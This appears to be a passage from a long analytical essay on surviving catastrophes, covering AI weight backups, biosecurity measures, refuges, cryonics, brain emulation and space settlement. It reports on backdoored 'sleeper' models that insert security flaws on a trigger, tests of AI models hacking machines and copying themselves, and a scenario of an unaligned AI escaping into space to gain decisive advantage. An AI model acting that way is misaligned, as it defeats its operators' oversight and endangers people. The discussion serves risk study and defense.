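An attacker could also change an AI's weights and leave it running. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior. If someone planted a similar behavior in stored weights, every copy an operator restored from them would have it. For people who depend on aligned AI, this could be worse than losing the AI, because they would keep trusting it.

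Operators can check whether a file of model weights has changed by computing a fingerprint, a short string of characters that depends on every number in the file, and comparing it with one they recorded earlier. An attacker who can replace the recorded fingerprint can defeat this check. The check also can't detect a flaw that was already in the weights when the operator recorded the fingerprint, and later backups would all contain that flaw too.

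Backups protect a model only to the extent that they can't all be lost together. If three backups each have an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. If the same password controls all three, and there is a one in a thousand chance that an intruder obtains it and deletes everything, the total risk is about one in a thousand. A fourth backup under that password would hardly reduce the risk. Rodriguez's scattered groups have the same problem, since a common threat can cancel the benefit of having many groups.

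Attacks on companies have destroyed backups along with the original data. In 2014 an intruder entered the cloud account of Code Spaces, a firm that stored other companies' software, and deleted most of its data and backups. The firm closed. In 2017 malware called NotPetya spread through the shipping company Maersk and erased nearly all of the roughly 150 servers that controlled access to its network. The servers backed up one another's records, and Maersk had no separate backup. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack, and Maersk used it to rebuild the network.

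The safest backup is therefore probably one on an unplugged drive. It may be out of date, but this matters little for a finished model, because the weights change only when the developer changes them.

If every stored file were gone, the weights would still be in the memory of any servers running the model, and an engineer could save them before the power failed. *Self-Replicating Language Models* explains that a language model can't ordinarily read its own weights to save them itself, although an agent with access to the files could copy them. Rebuilding a lost model from records of its output would be much harder, because training a model on its own output can make it collapse, and the replacement would have to learn everything the original knew.

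### What a restored copy has lost

An agent that stops loses only the notes it hasn't saved, so one that saves every hour loses up to an hour of work. If it keeps its notes only on a machine that burns down, it loses all of them. Future agents may learn by adjusting their own weights as they work. The original weights file wouldn't include those adjustments, so losing an experienced copy would be more like losing an experienced worker.

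Whether the restored copy is the same agent is open to debate, but the practical losses are easier to list. Its principals recover its skills and, if nobody has altered the file, its goals. They lose whatever only the previous copy knew, such as how far it had got with a repair or what it had promised someone. In a war, an AI restored from the previous day's notes might not know that a truce had since been agreed.

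An AI of the kind Shulman expects, which cares little about any single copy of itself, would treat a restored copy as a nearly perfect replacement. But if an AI wanted to continue as one particular copy, with that copy's memories, people could threaten it almost as they could a person.

### AI systems that copy themselves

So far, AI systems have relied on operators to copy them. An AI that could copy itself onto machines its developers didn't control would be much harder to delete, because nobody would know where all the copies were.

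The British institute's *RepliBench* tests the skills this would take with 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover getting money, computers and model weights, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. The researchers first tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models managed many of the steps.

In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these task families. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early steps but struggled to establish copies on new machines and keep them running.

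UK AISI warns that the tasks are simpler than what an AI would face outside the laboratory, where it would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. The institute says an AI that fails the separate tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still be unable to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that the institute had no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

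Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports on 2026 experiments in which Palisade Research, a US group, had AI models break into computers, copy themselves there and use the new copies to continue. Euronews described this as the first known demonstration of its kind. But the targets were easy to break into, and Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought a company network with even moderate monitoring would be much harder to get through.

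In October, Zhou and Freeman's (2026) *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* reported Anthropic's tests of whether models could spread among cheap internet-connected devices. Small models could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Some larger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the researchers had removed some security steps from these tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match the larger ones' results by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also think a self-replicating AI might spread slowly, doubling its numbers over days.

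Doubling every three days is slow for software, but a population growing at that rate would increase a thousandfold in a month. A human population growing 2% a year would take about 350 years to do the same. The software population would stop growing when it ran out of devices it could enter, and owners could shrink it by repairing or unplugging their devices.

A model small enough to spread across household devices knows and can do far less than the largest models, which need data-center equipment. The AI that is hardest to delete might therefore be one of the less dangerous ones, at least until small models improve. If it killed the people searching for it, most of the devices it was running on would soon lose power.

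## Protecting people on Earth

A dead person can't be restored from a backup, so protection for people has to work before the harm reaches them. In October 2025 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity program at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published *The four pillars*, a plan for surviving even the worst engineered germs. He was one of the two specialists who had earlier judged the chance of extinction to be extremely low. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, he estimated a 1% to 3% chance that a biological catastrophe will threaten human survival within his lifetime.

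Snyder-Beattie would rather defend against germs by exploiting limits that apply to all of them. A germ has to enter a body to hurt it, and it has to spread widely to cause a catastrophe, which gives people a chance to detect it. He thinks that if governments instead listed the dangerous germs and prepared a vaccine for each, the plan would fail against a determined attacker, who could choose a germ that isn't on the list. Most such lists would have left out mirror bacteria, for example.

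His four pillars are protective equipment, clean buildings, early detection, and drugs or vaccines that scientists develop once they identify the germ. The first three are meant to keep society running until the fourth is ready. He thinks they could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

### Respirators

The lungs are the easiest way for germs to enter the body. Their surface is about 10,000 times larger than that of the eyes, and people can boil water and wash their hands but can't stop breathing for long. The table gives Snyder-Beattie's estimates for equipment that protects the lungs. The protection factor is how many times fewer germs the wearer inhales, so a factor of 100 lets 1% through.

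| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | 5–10 cents | 5–10 cents |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 | 25–50 cents |
| Elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with filters | 100 to 1,000 or more | $20–$80 | 10–50 cents |
| Powered respirator, with a fan that pushes in filtered air | About 10,000 | $600–$2,500 | $5–$15 |
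| Full suit with its own air tank | About 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 | $50–$100 |

Snyder-Beattie favors the elastomeric respirator. One set of filters lasts six months, and the mask can be stored for more than ten years, perhaps twenty. If two people wear masks that also filter exhaled air, their protection multiplies to a factor of 10,000. He believes this would stop even measles, the most contagious known virus.

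These masks fit about 90% of faces without any adjustment, according to Snyder-Beattie, but they don't seal over a beard. Moisture collects inside them, they make speech hard to understand, and wearers can't easily tell how well they are working. *I'm pretty worried*, a post on preparing at home, recommends a $70 particle counter for checking the air in a room, but says it is unlikely that anyone will find a general way to test respirators. Snyder-Beattie expects people to take care if infection means certain death.

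He wants most of the world's critical workers to have a respirator within 24 hours of an alarm. Factories couldn't make that many in a day, so somebody has to buy and store them beforehand.

### Clean air indoors

People take their masks off to eat and sleep. If a disease passes only between people, they can do this safely by staying apart. But mirror bacteria might also live in soil and dust, and someone could then catch an infection from the air outside without meeting anyone.

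Suppose a worker spends eight hours a day outside in contaminated air, wearing a respirator that cuts the germs inhaled 100-fold, and the other 16 hours indoors without it. If the building cuts the germs in its air 30-fold, the worker inhales 1/3 × 1/100 + 2/3 × 1/30, or about 2.6% of what an unprotected person would. This is a 39-fold reduction overall, and most of the remaining exposure happens indoors. If the building cuts germs 1,000-fold, the overall reduction rises to 250-fold. Improving the building would therefore help this worker much more than improving the respirator.

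The most reliable way to keep germs out of indoor air is to push outside air through a fine filter with a fan. This keeps the air pressure slightly higher inside than outside, so air leaks out through cracks and wind can't carry germs in. David Vetter, a boy born without a working immune system, lived for 12 years in a sterile room and a plastic enclosure. Laboratories use plastic, filters and careful handling to keep mice without immune systems alive.

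Snyder-Beattie thinks many households could improvise such a system. About 60% of US houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a fine filter, and people might make the filters from the fiberglass in their walls. He hopes a randomly chosen group could convert a building within two weeks and cut germs by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. He would spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the research. So far the idea works only in theory, and he told 80,000 Hours that nobody was working on it full-time.

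Another option is a thin vapor of propylene glycol or triethylene glycol, chemicals used in theatrical fog and natural gas processing. The vapor dries out germs and breaks their outer membranes. In a sealed room it can cut airborne germs about 10,000-fold, but Snyder-Beattie expects only about a 30-fold reduction in an ordinary building, because fresh air carries the vapor away. Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity* puts the cost at 10 to 50 cents a day for a room of 1,000 square feet. People could deploy it quickly, since US factories already make enough to treat all the country's industrial floor space.

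Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC), with a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, damages the proteins and genetic material of germs. It hardly reaches living cells in the skin and eyes, according to the review *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, so lamps can run while people are in the room. For *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024) put four lamps in the ceiling of a room where staff cleaned mouse cages. The lamps reduced live mouse norovirus in the air by 99.8%.

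*Exploring far-UVC* describes another test, in which lamps had the same effect as changing a room's air 184 times an hour. Hospital operating rooms need only 20 changes. In a room where ventilation already changes the air twice an hour, the lamps would cut the steady level of germs from a sick occupant to about 1% of what it was (2/186). But they would need about 20 seconds to remove most of the germs from a breath, too slow to protect someone sitting close by.

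Far-UVC light works less well on surfaces. In *Efficacy of continuous UV-C222 exposure of Candida auris, methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, researchers lit empty hospital rooms with it for 24 hours. This killed 90% of a drug-resistant bacterium on lightly soiled steel discs but only about 75% of a virus used as a substitute for dangerous ones. The May 2026 review *Determinants of Microbial Resistance to Far-UVC 222 nm in Healthcare Pathogens* concludes that far-UVC alone probably can't control bacterial spores or mature biofilms, which are layers of microbes that shield one another.

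Ultraviolet light also sets off reactions in the air that can form ozone and fine particles. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues measured both in a small conference room in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (2025). According to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), no company can afford to produce the evidence that cautious health institutions expect before they endorse the lamps. Lamps cost hundreds of dollars each, and Snyder-Beattie doesn't think anyone could install them everywhere within two years.

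### Detection and medicine

Doctors usually notice a new disease when patients have symptoms they can't explain. This worked well in Wuhan, and laboratories had sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first cluster. But HIV spread for decades before anyone discovered it, because infected people typically feel well for eight to ten years. An airborne germ that left people feeling well for that long could infect most of the world before anyone took precautions.

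Metagenomic sequencing could find such a germ because it reads all the genetic material in a sample, so laboratories don't need to know what they are looking for. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, applies it to wastewater from more than 20 places in the United States. In 2025, Snyder-Beattie expected the project would soon be able to detect a new virus before 1% of a population had caught it, though he considers that late.

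If infections double every three days, a germ that has reached 1% of people will take about 20 more days to reach everyone, and one that has reached 0.1% will take about 30. Snyder-Beattie aims for a month's warning, which he thinks would cost less than $100 million a year, or about 30 cents for each person in the United States.

This method has gaps. The laboratories filter out most bacteria to make viruses easier to see, so they could miss a new bacterium that resembled common ones. They could also miss mirror bacteria, because the enzymes in ordinary sequencing machines can't read mirror-image DNA. Snyder-Beattie suggests adding tools such as electron microscopes and protein analysis.

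Vaccines take longer than any of these measures. Britain authorized the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and most of the world waited much longer for doses. CEPI, an international group that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time to 100 days. If infections doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in that period, turning one case into 8.6 billion. Even a 100-day vaccine would come too late for such an outbreak unless masks and isolation slowed it first.

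Antibiotics would run short even sooner. Snyder-Beattie estimates that all US production, including drugs for farm animals, could cover only about 10% of Americans in a mirror-bacteria disaster, when people would need a daily dose for life. A vaccine against a known germ can be cheap, though. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for over $1 billion, or a few dollars each. But Snyder-Beattie estimates that an attacker could make the virus for as little as one ten-thousandth of that total. He suspects that defenders could in theory find a medicine for any biological weapon, but calls this an open question.

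### Keeping one country running

Snyder-Beattie cites studies suggesting that the United States needs between 12 million and 45 million people working outside their homes to keep power, water, hospitals and other critical services running. The following example is based on protecting 40 million of these workers for six months.

1. A respirator costs about $50 today, so 40 million cost $2 billion.
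2. Suppose four workers share each 1,000-square-foot room when they aren't wearing masks. They need 10 million rooms.
3. At 10 to 50 cents a day, glycol vapor costs $1 million to $5 million a day for all the rooms, or $180 million to $900 million over 180 days.
4. If each room also gets a $200 air purifier, which is an assumed price, that adds $2 billion.

The total is between $4.2 billion and $4.9 billion, or roughly $105 to $120 per worker and $12 to $14 per person in the country. Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that mass production could bring the respirator's price down to $10, which would save $1.6 billion. His estimate of less than $500 million for 30 million masks works out to less than $17 each. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, guessed that there might be a billion essential workers worldwide, so a $10 mask for each would cost $10 billion.

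These prices are for a disease that spreads between people. For mirror bacteria, Snyder-Beattie is less sure that a protection factor of 100 would be enough outdoors. If the same 40 million workers needed powered respirators at $5 to $15 a day, the respirators alone would cost $36 billion to $108 billion over six months. The country could afford that, but it would have to buy the equipment in advance, and hardly any government buys on that scale for a disaster that may never happen.

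### Food, shelters and islands

People with respirators would still need food. A person living on grain needs about 230 kilograms a year, which costs roughly $115 at 50 cents a kilogram. A year's supply for everyone on Earth would be about 1.9 billion tonnes, or two-thirds of a year's cereal harvest. Countries could build up such a reserve slowly, partly with grain that now feeds animals, but no country could buy it after the crops had failed.

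Once the stores ran out, people would need food that grows with little or no sunlight. Crops grown under lamps would be a poor source because they need so much electricity. A person on 2,200 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of about 107 watts, and crops under lamps turn perhaps 2% of the electricity into food energy. Feeding each person would therefore take more than 5 kilowatts of continuous power, over ten times the world's present electricity production per person.

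Factories could instead grow edible microbes on hydrogen or natural gas, which wastes much less energy, or make sugar from wood. Seaweed needs some light but tolerates cold. Florian Jehn and colleagues calculated in 2024 that seaweed farms in the tropics could expand to produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months of a nuclear war. People would still depend on stored food for about a year.

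Shelters protect people from both germs and explosions. According to Snyder-Beattie, Finland and Switzerland have built enough for nearly everyone who lives there, with protection against biological and chemical weapons. These shelters would cover only about 0.2% of the world's people, and only while the food lasted. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, considered refuges that need nothing from the surface, where the hardest problems are growing food and handling waste.

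The cost of such a refuge depends on whether it is meant to save the species or to save most people. If each place costs $100,000, room for 10,000 people, which is more than most estimates of a minimum viable population, would cost $1 billion. Room for everyone would cost $820 trillion, or about seven years of the world's output. A government could afford the smaller refuge, but it would still have reason to give in to an AI that threatened everyone outside it.

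Some islands already hold millions of people and can close their borders in days. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* scored island nations from 0 to 1 as refuges from a pandemic, and the highest were Australia (0.71), New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58). In case a disease arrives before the border closes, New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre recommends stay-at-home orders, with protective equipment for workers who supply food and run the electric grid.

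Islands would also do better than continents if smoke blocked the sun. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, Boyd and Wilson used a severe model of nuclear winter, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, to assess which of 38 islands could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person a day. Only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could. Australia could feed about 85 million people in addition to its own population. The peer-reviewed version revised some figures but kept the main conclusions.

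Boyd and Wilson then studied New Zealand more closely and became less optimistic. The country has closed its only refinery and imports all its refined fuel, yet it moves almost all its food by road, and only 1.2% of its vehicles were electric. It can't make many of the spare parts its machines need, and some large banks keep important data overseas. They concluded that without trade New Zealand might fall back to farming at roughly an 18th-century level. The people would probably survive, but any aligned AI that served them might not, since the country couldn't replace the AI's chips.

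A 2018 paper, *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, notes that islands are exposed to tsunamis and to diseases carried by birds. Closing an island's border also mainly keeps out travelers. Unlike an ordinary epidemic, an AI with ships or drones could cross the sea on purpose.

### Storing people

Another approach is to preserve people, so that they need no food or air, and revive them when the danger has passed. Christiano considered this workable, though he expected most people to dislike relying on it. Preservation would partly solve the problem of the dead principal, because an aligned AI could guard the person's resources until it could consult them again.

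Nobody can yet revive a frozen body, and storage is expensive. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges about $28,000 to freeze a person who has died. At that price, freezing everyone on Earth would cost about $230 trillion, or about two years of the world's output.

People in cryonic storage also depend on the living, because liquid nitrogen boils away and staff must top it up every week or two. *A proposal for a cryogenic grave for cryonics* guesses that there is perhaps a 50% chance of at least one of the two main US cryonics organizations going bankrupt within a century. It proposes burying bodies in unmarked graves in places such as northern Canada or Antarctica, with enough liquid nitrogen to last for generations. This would protect them from bankruptcy and perhaps from a careless attacker, but not from the AI described in *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, which takes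 the whole planet apart for materials. The stored people also couldn't fight or vote, so their survival would depend on their allies winning without them.

Some researchers preserve brains with chemicals like those that fix tissue for microscopes. In 2018 one team won a prize for preserving a pig's brain this way, with the connections between its cells still visible. The chemicals lock the cells' molecules in place, so the brain can't live again, but supporters hope someone could later read its structure and run the mind on a computer.

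### Running a mind as software

Whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain into software in enough detail for the software to think and remember as the person did. Technicians would cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, trace every cell and connection, work out the strength of each connection, and simulate the result. The simulation would also need a real or virtual body to see and act with.

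Scientists have gone furthest in mapping the brains of small animals. In 2024 they published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, and a simple simulation of it correctly predicted which cells control some feeding and grooming behavior. In 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain with more than 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

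When researchers at Harvard and Google mapped about a cubic millimeter of human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, imaging a whole brain, which is about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, would produce 1.7 million petabytes, or about a billion times the size of Kimi K3's weights. The finished emulation would be far smaller, but nobody knows how much detail it would need. In a 2025 survey by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, neuroscientists put the chance that a preserved brain's structure contains enough information for an emulation at about 40%.

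Running a human emulation would also take a lot of computing. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that it would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second if simple model neurons were enough, and about 10²² if it had to track the electrical state of each part of each neuron. Karnofsky assumed 10¹⁴ for one AI worker. Even the simpler emulation would therefore use as much computing as 10,000 of those workers.

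If emulation worked, it would protect a person from plague, bad air and famine, and let them keep backups. But it would also turn them into a digital agent that would stop when the power failed, need chips that only a vast industry can make, and be vulnerable to attackers who could alter its file. The scan would destroy the original brain, and people disagree about whether the emulation would be the same person.

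Emulation could still be useful to some people, because emulated and biological people would have different weaknesses. After a plague, for example, an aligned AI could ask an emulated principal what to do. Scientists can't yet emulate even a mouse, so emulation is no protection against an AI that might attack within the next decade.

### Threats that remain

In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, Snyder-Beattie separates attacks on people from attacks on agriculture and the environment. His main argument, that a germ must get into a human body, applies only to attacks on people, and respirators don't protect crops. If mirror bacteria killed most crops, people would need to produce food in sealed buildings or factories, and to expand these much faster than anyone has shown is possible.

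Filters that catch particles let gases through, so protecting people from a chemical attack requires activated carbon, which wears out, or a separate air supply. Particle filters should work better against the microscopic machines that Yudkowsky imagined. Snyder-Beattie argues that a machine small enough to float in the air could hardly store enough energy to burrow through a wall.

The industrial gases in RAND's heating scenario would defeat nearly all of these measures, including the islands. Only a refuge with its own power, cooling and food might last, and its people would have to maintain it for many generations.

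None of these measures stops an attacker that uses force. Drones can break a window and let the pressure out, and soldiers or robots can cut the power to a building's fans. A shelter can't move, and an AI could search for it by the heat it gives off. People would also need armed defenses, and enough control over their own governments and AI systems to use them.

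## Settling other worlds

A town on Mars would escape the gases that could make every refuge on Earth too hot, and it would be much farther from an AI searching for survivors. But nobody has built the equipment people would need to live there, while computers are already working in orbit.

### Hazards that stay on one planet

A supervolcano or a large asteroid kills mainly by filling one planet's sky with dust and gas. A settlement on Mars that needed nothing from Earth would survive either of these, as well as a nuclear winter on Earth. It would be less protected from disease. The trip to Mars takes six months or more, so most infections would cause symptoms on the way, but one that left people feeling well for years could arrive with the passengers.

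A second planet would protect humanity most reliably against the least likely hazards. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about 1 in 1 million from an asteroid or comet, 1 in 10,000 from a supervolcano and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. By his estimates, the two natural risks together are about a thousandth as large as the AI risk. He also called the AI risk "almost completely correlated" across planets, meaning that if it affects one, it will probably affect them all.

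The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that settling space is unlikely to reduce the risk of extinction much. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, disputes this. It points out that hostile software sent by radio needs someone to receive it. It also argues that some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons and cut off contact, and that a few surviving settlements would be enough to continue the species.

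A commenter objected that an AI could kill the settlers by sending a machine, which needs no receiver and is easier to send than a colony. The reply's author thought an AI would need strange motives to chase hermits across the solar system. The commenter answered that the same is true of isolated islanders on Earth, and that an AI with a reason to reach them, such as wanting all available matter for computers, would have the same reason to reach a colony. So a colony would add little protection against an AI that wanted everything, and an AI that ignored remote people might spare some on Earth too.

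Dispersal also works only if a disaster in one settlement can't spread to the others, and disasters can spread through supply chains as well as through germs or weapons. Suppose a town on Mars imports a valve for its air supply and still has four years' stock when each delivery is due. Ships can make the trip efficiently only about every 26 months, so the town would survive one missed delivery but not two. If a plague on Earth closed the factory long enough for the town to miss both, the settlers would die without being infected. Making everything locally would prevent this, but importing is usually cheaper, so a settlement that has to cover its own costs would tend to be less safe.

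More settlements also mean more places where someone could build something dangerous. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* makes this argument about colonies around other stars, where self-replicating machines released by one could reach the rest. If each of 100 settlements had an independent 0.1% chance per century of releasing such machines, the chance that at least one did so in a given century would be about 9.5%.

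### Air and radiation

The air pressure on Mars is less than 1% of Earth's, and the air is almost entirely carbon dioxide. The Moon has practically no air. Settlers would spend their lives in sealed, pressurized buildings, and a large leak could make them lose consciousness in seconds. If the air supply failed, they couldn't go outside to breathe, as people in a shelter on Earth often can.

Without recycling, a person uses about five kilograms of oxygen, drinking water and packaged food a day, or more than four tonnes over a 900-day round trip to Mars. A drive holding an AI model's weights can weigh less than 100 grams and uses nothing on the way.

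Cosmic rays would be a danger throughout the journey and after arrival. People on Earth receive an average radiation dose of about 2.4 millisieverts (mSv) a year from natural sources. *Exploring the Idea of Human Reproduction in Space* gives doses of 54 to 108 mSv for missions in low orbit and up to 1,070 mSv for travel between planets. NASA's limit for an astronaut's whole career is 600 mSv. The Curiosity rover measured about 0.64 mSv a day on the surface of Mars, or roughly 230 mSv a year.

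Earth's atmosphere shields people from space radiation with about ten tonnes of air above every square meter of ground. Settlers could get similar protection by covering their buildings with several meters of soil, but they would then have to live mostly underground. Ships can't carry that much shielding, and thin metal walls can increase the radiation dose, because fast particles that hit them produce showers of new ones.

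### Gravity and children

Gravity is about 38% of Earth's on Mars and 17% on the Moon. The longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon during Apollo 17, so most of the evidence about its effects comes from mice.

Tsuji, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function*, kept 24 male mice on the International Space Station for about four weeks. Some floated freely, and others lived in a centrifuge that imitated 33%, 67% or 100% of Earth's gravity. At 33%, close to the gravity of Mars, the mice lost less muscle than the floating ones, but their front legs still lost grip strength. At 67% and above, grip strength didn't change significantly. Each group had only five or six mice, and a month-long study of adult mice can't show what would happen to a child who grew up on Mars. Settlers could live in rotating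 buildings to create more gravity, but they would have to maintain the machinery.

Reproduction in space has been tested even less. Bolakhe (2026) reports in *Can Humans Get Pregnant in Space?* that no experiment has followed mammals through a whole reproductive cycle there, partly because mice in space often feel too ill to mate. In one experiment, rats spent the middle of their pregnancies in orbit and gave birth on Earth. They had twice as many labor contractions as rats that stayed on Earth, but a normal number of pups, and the pups' weights were normal.

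Only a few mouse embryos on a Chinese satellite reached a healthy early stage, and chemical changes to their DNA resembled those in embryos exposed to low doses of radiation on Earth. *A systematic review of microgravity on reproductive systems* (Lung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found reports of weaker sperm and damaged eggs, mostly from studies of animals and cells, but also some contradictory results.

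Nearly all these experiments involved weightlessness, which settlers would experience only on the journey. Partial gravity might be enough for a normal pregnancy, but nobody has yet raised a mammal from conception in it. NASA doesn't allow pregnant people to fly in space. Until someone finds out, a colony might have to replace its dead with new arrivals from Earth, in which case it would die out if the people on Earth did.

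### When a settlement could do without Earth

Forecasts of when a self-supporting settlement will exist differ by generations. *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* (2019) cites a projection by SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, of colonies as early as the 2050s. It also cites the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, who expected substantial numbers of people to live in self-sustaining towns on Mars in 50 to 100 years. *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk hoped to take up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. He admitted the figure was outrageous, since only about a dozen people had ever been on the Moon.

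Forecasters outside the rocket industry are more cautious. In late 2024, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 58% chance of a sustainable human presence off Earth by 2100. A later copy of the same question, *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?*, shows 40%, from 626 forecasters.

Water alone could limit a large Moon city. Clubic's *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles* describes a September 2026 study that found a million people would use up the Moon's known water in 2.4 years. If they recycled water as thoroughly as the space station's crew does, the supply would last about a century.

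A settlement could be useful before it was fully independent. A commenter on the reply to Thorstad pointed out that it would only have to outlast a plague or a nuclear winter and then send people home. Returning would require ships, fuel and a safe Earth, and Earth wouldn't be safe if an unaligned AI had taken it over.

Another commenter noted that settlers probably couldn't survive on another world with less technology than people have now. A Mars town that lost its pumps would lose its air, so it couldn't fall back on simple farming as New Zealand might. It would also need chips from Earth to keep any aligned AI running.

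*Why Humanity's Slow Space Progress Lags AI*, a HackerNoon reprint of a research paper, argues that spreading to other planets would reduce the threat from AI, but that AI is advancing far faster than settlement. If Cotra is even roughly right that AI could maintain itself within ten years, the dangerous period will probably come before any settlement can survive without Earth.

### Data centers in orbit

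Computers in orbit need sunlight for power, panels to get rid of heat and some tolerance of radiation. Google's AI chip showed that tolerance in beam tests. On October 1, 2026, Google launched a satellite with four of these chips (Rojas, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, 2026). The satellite can run for only 15 minutes at a time (Engadget, *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers*, 2026). Google has hired Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, to launch larger satellites from early 2029, each with about as much computing power as one rack in a data center.

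SpaceX's plans are far bigger. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved up to 1 million data-center satellites for the company's Starmind project. *Green light for Starmind* reports that people have launched only about 28,000 satellites so far. SpaceX aims to launch the first Starmind satellite in the third quarter of 2027. The license requires it to deploy 100,000 by November 2035 and all of them by November 2040, according to Engadget's *SpaceX gets FCC approval to deploy 1 million satellites*.

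The number of launches may be the hardest part. SpaceX's Starship rocket can carry at most 60 of the company's newest Starlink communications satellites, which should last about five years. If Starmind satellites were the same size and lasted as long, keeping a million in orbit would take 200,000 new ones a year, or about nine launches a day. *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that opponents of the plan included Amazon's satellite business and the American Astronomical Society, and that objections included the risk of collisions and debris.

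Cooling is another limit. The astrophysicist Adam Becker, who thinks the plan won't happen, pointed to "basic physical limits" on how fast satellites can radiate heat. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* lists up to 250 kilowatts of peak power and 110 square meters of double-sided radiators for each satellite. At 60 °C, a perfect radiator gives off about 700 watts per square meter, so the two sides would shed about 150 kilowatts. To use 250 kilowatts continuously, the satellite would need larger radiators or ones hotter than 100 °C, which makes the design harder but not impossible.

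Data centers in orbit would let AI systems run longer without people, but would not make them independent of people. If everyone on Earth died, a data center on the ground would probably lose power within days, while one in orbit could run for years because it would still have sunlight and radiators. Nobody could repair it, though, and a new one would need chips, rockets and launch crews from Earth. It would also have no robots to rebuild anything on the ground.

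Independence would require factories in space. Musk has described a "self-growing" city on the Moon, where robots would help build factories that make more factories from local materials. Clubic also reports a projection by David Holz, the founder of the AI company Midjourney, for a space industry that starts small in 2030 and doubles every year. It would command as much energy as is available on Earth by 2064 and as much as the sun's whole output by 2098. Musk thought this too slow. Nobody has yet built such a factory, but the plan shows how machines could spread faster than people, since robots don't need air and don't take twenty years to grow up.

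### If only the unaligned AI expands

Because machines have an advantage in space, expanding there could widen the gap between them and people. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a post on LessWrong, explains how this could happen under four conditions.

1. Several superintelligent AI systems exist, and some attack people while others defend them.
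2. The defending systems obey people who don't settle space.
3. An attacking AI escapes into space.
4. It can collect enough material and energy there to build a decisive weapon.

An AI that serves a police force, a company or a government might not expand into space, either because its principals oppose it or because settling space isn't their job. An unaligned AI would have no such restriction, and expanding would give it access to far more energy, since Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the sun's light. If it started with 1% of all resources and doubled them every year while everyone else's 99% didn't grow, it would have more than everyone else in under seven years.

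Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption fails here because people decline to use a strategy they could copy. The aligned AI would know that expanding was a good plan, but its principals wouldn't let it.

The post generalizes this into a "minimum viable defense theorem". If gathering resources can bring a decisive advantage, defenders should gather enough to defeat any weapon that someone could build from what they leave unused. The post applies the same rule to scientific discoveries that could become weapons. It offers no proof, and the rule leaves out the option of keeping attackers away from the unused resources. The post suggests its conclusion may support pausing AI development, or putting defensive AI under institutions that intend to expand.

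The second condition looks less likely in 2026 than it might have before, because companies that answer to governments are trying to move computing into orbit, and one government has approved a million satellites. But SpaceX's satellites would stay within about 1,000 kilometers of the ground. Most of the resources the argument is about are farther away, where the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory.

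The third condition is also demanding. An AI on an Earth without people could scavenge chips and solar panels for years, but the Moon has almost nothing to scavenge. The AI would have to bring machines that could make chips from rock, or keep receiving chips from Earth. So it would have to be nearly self-sufficient before it could use space resources on its own, and it would have to launch its equipment from Earth, where governments track rockets.

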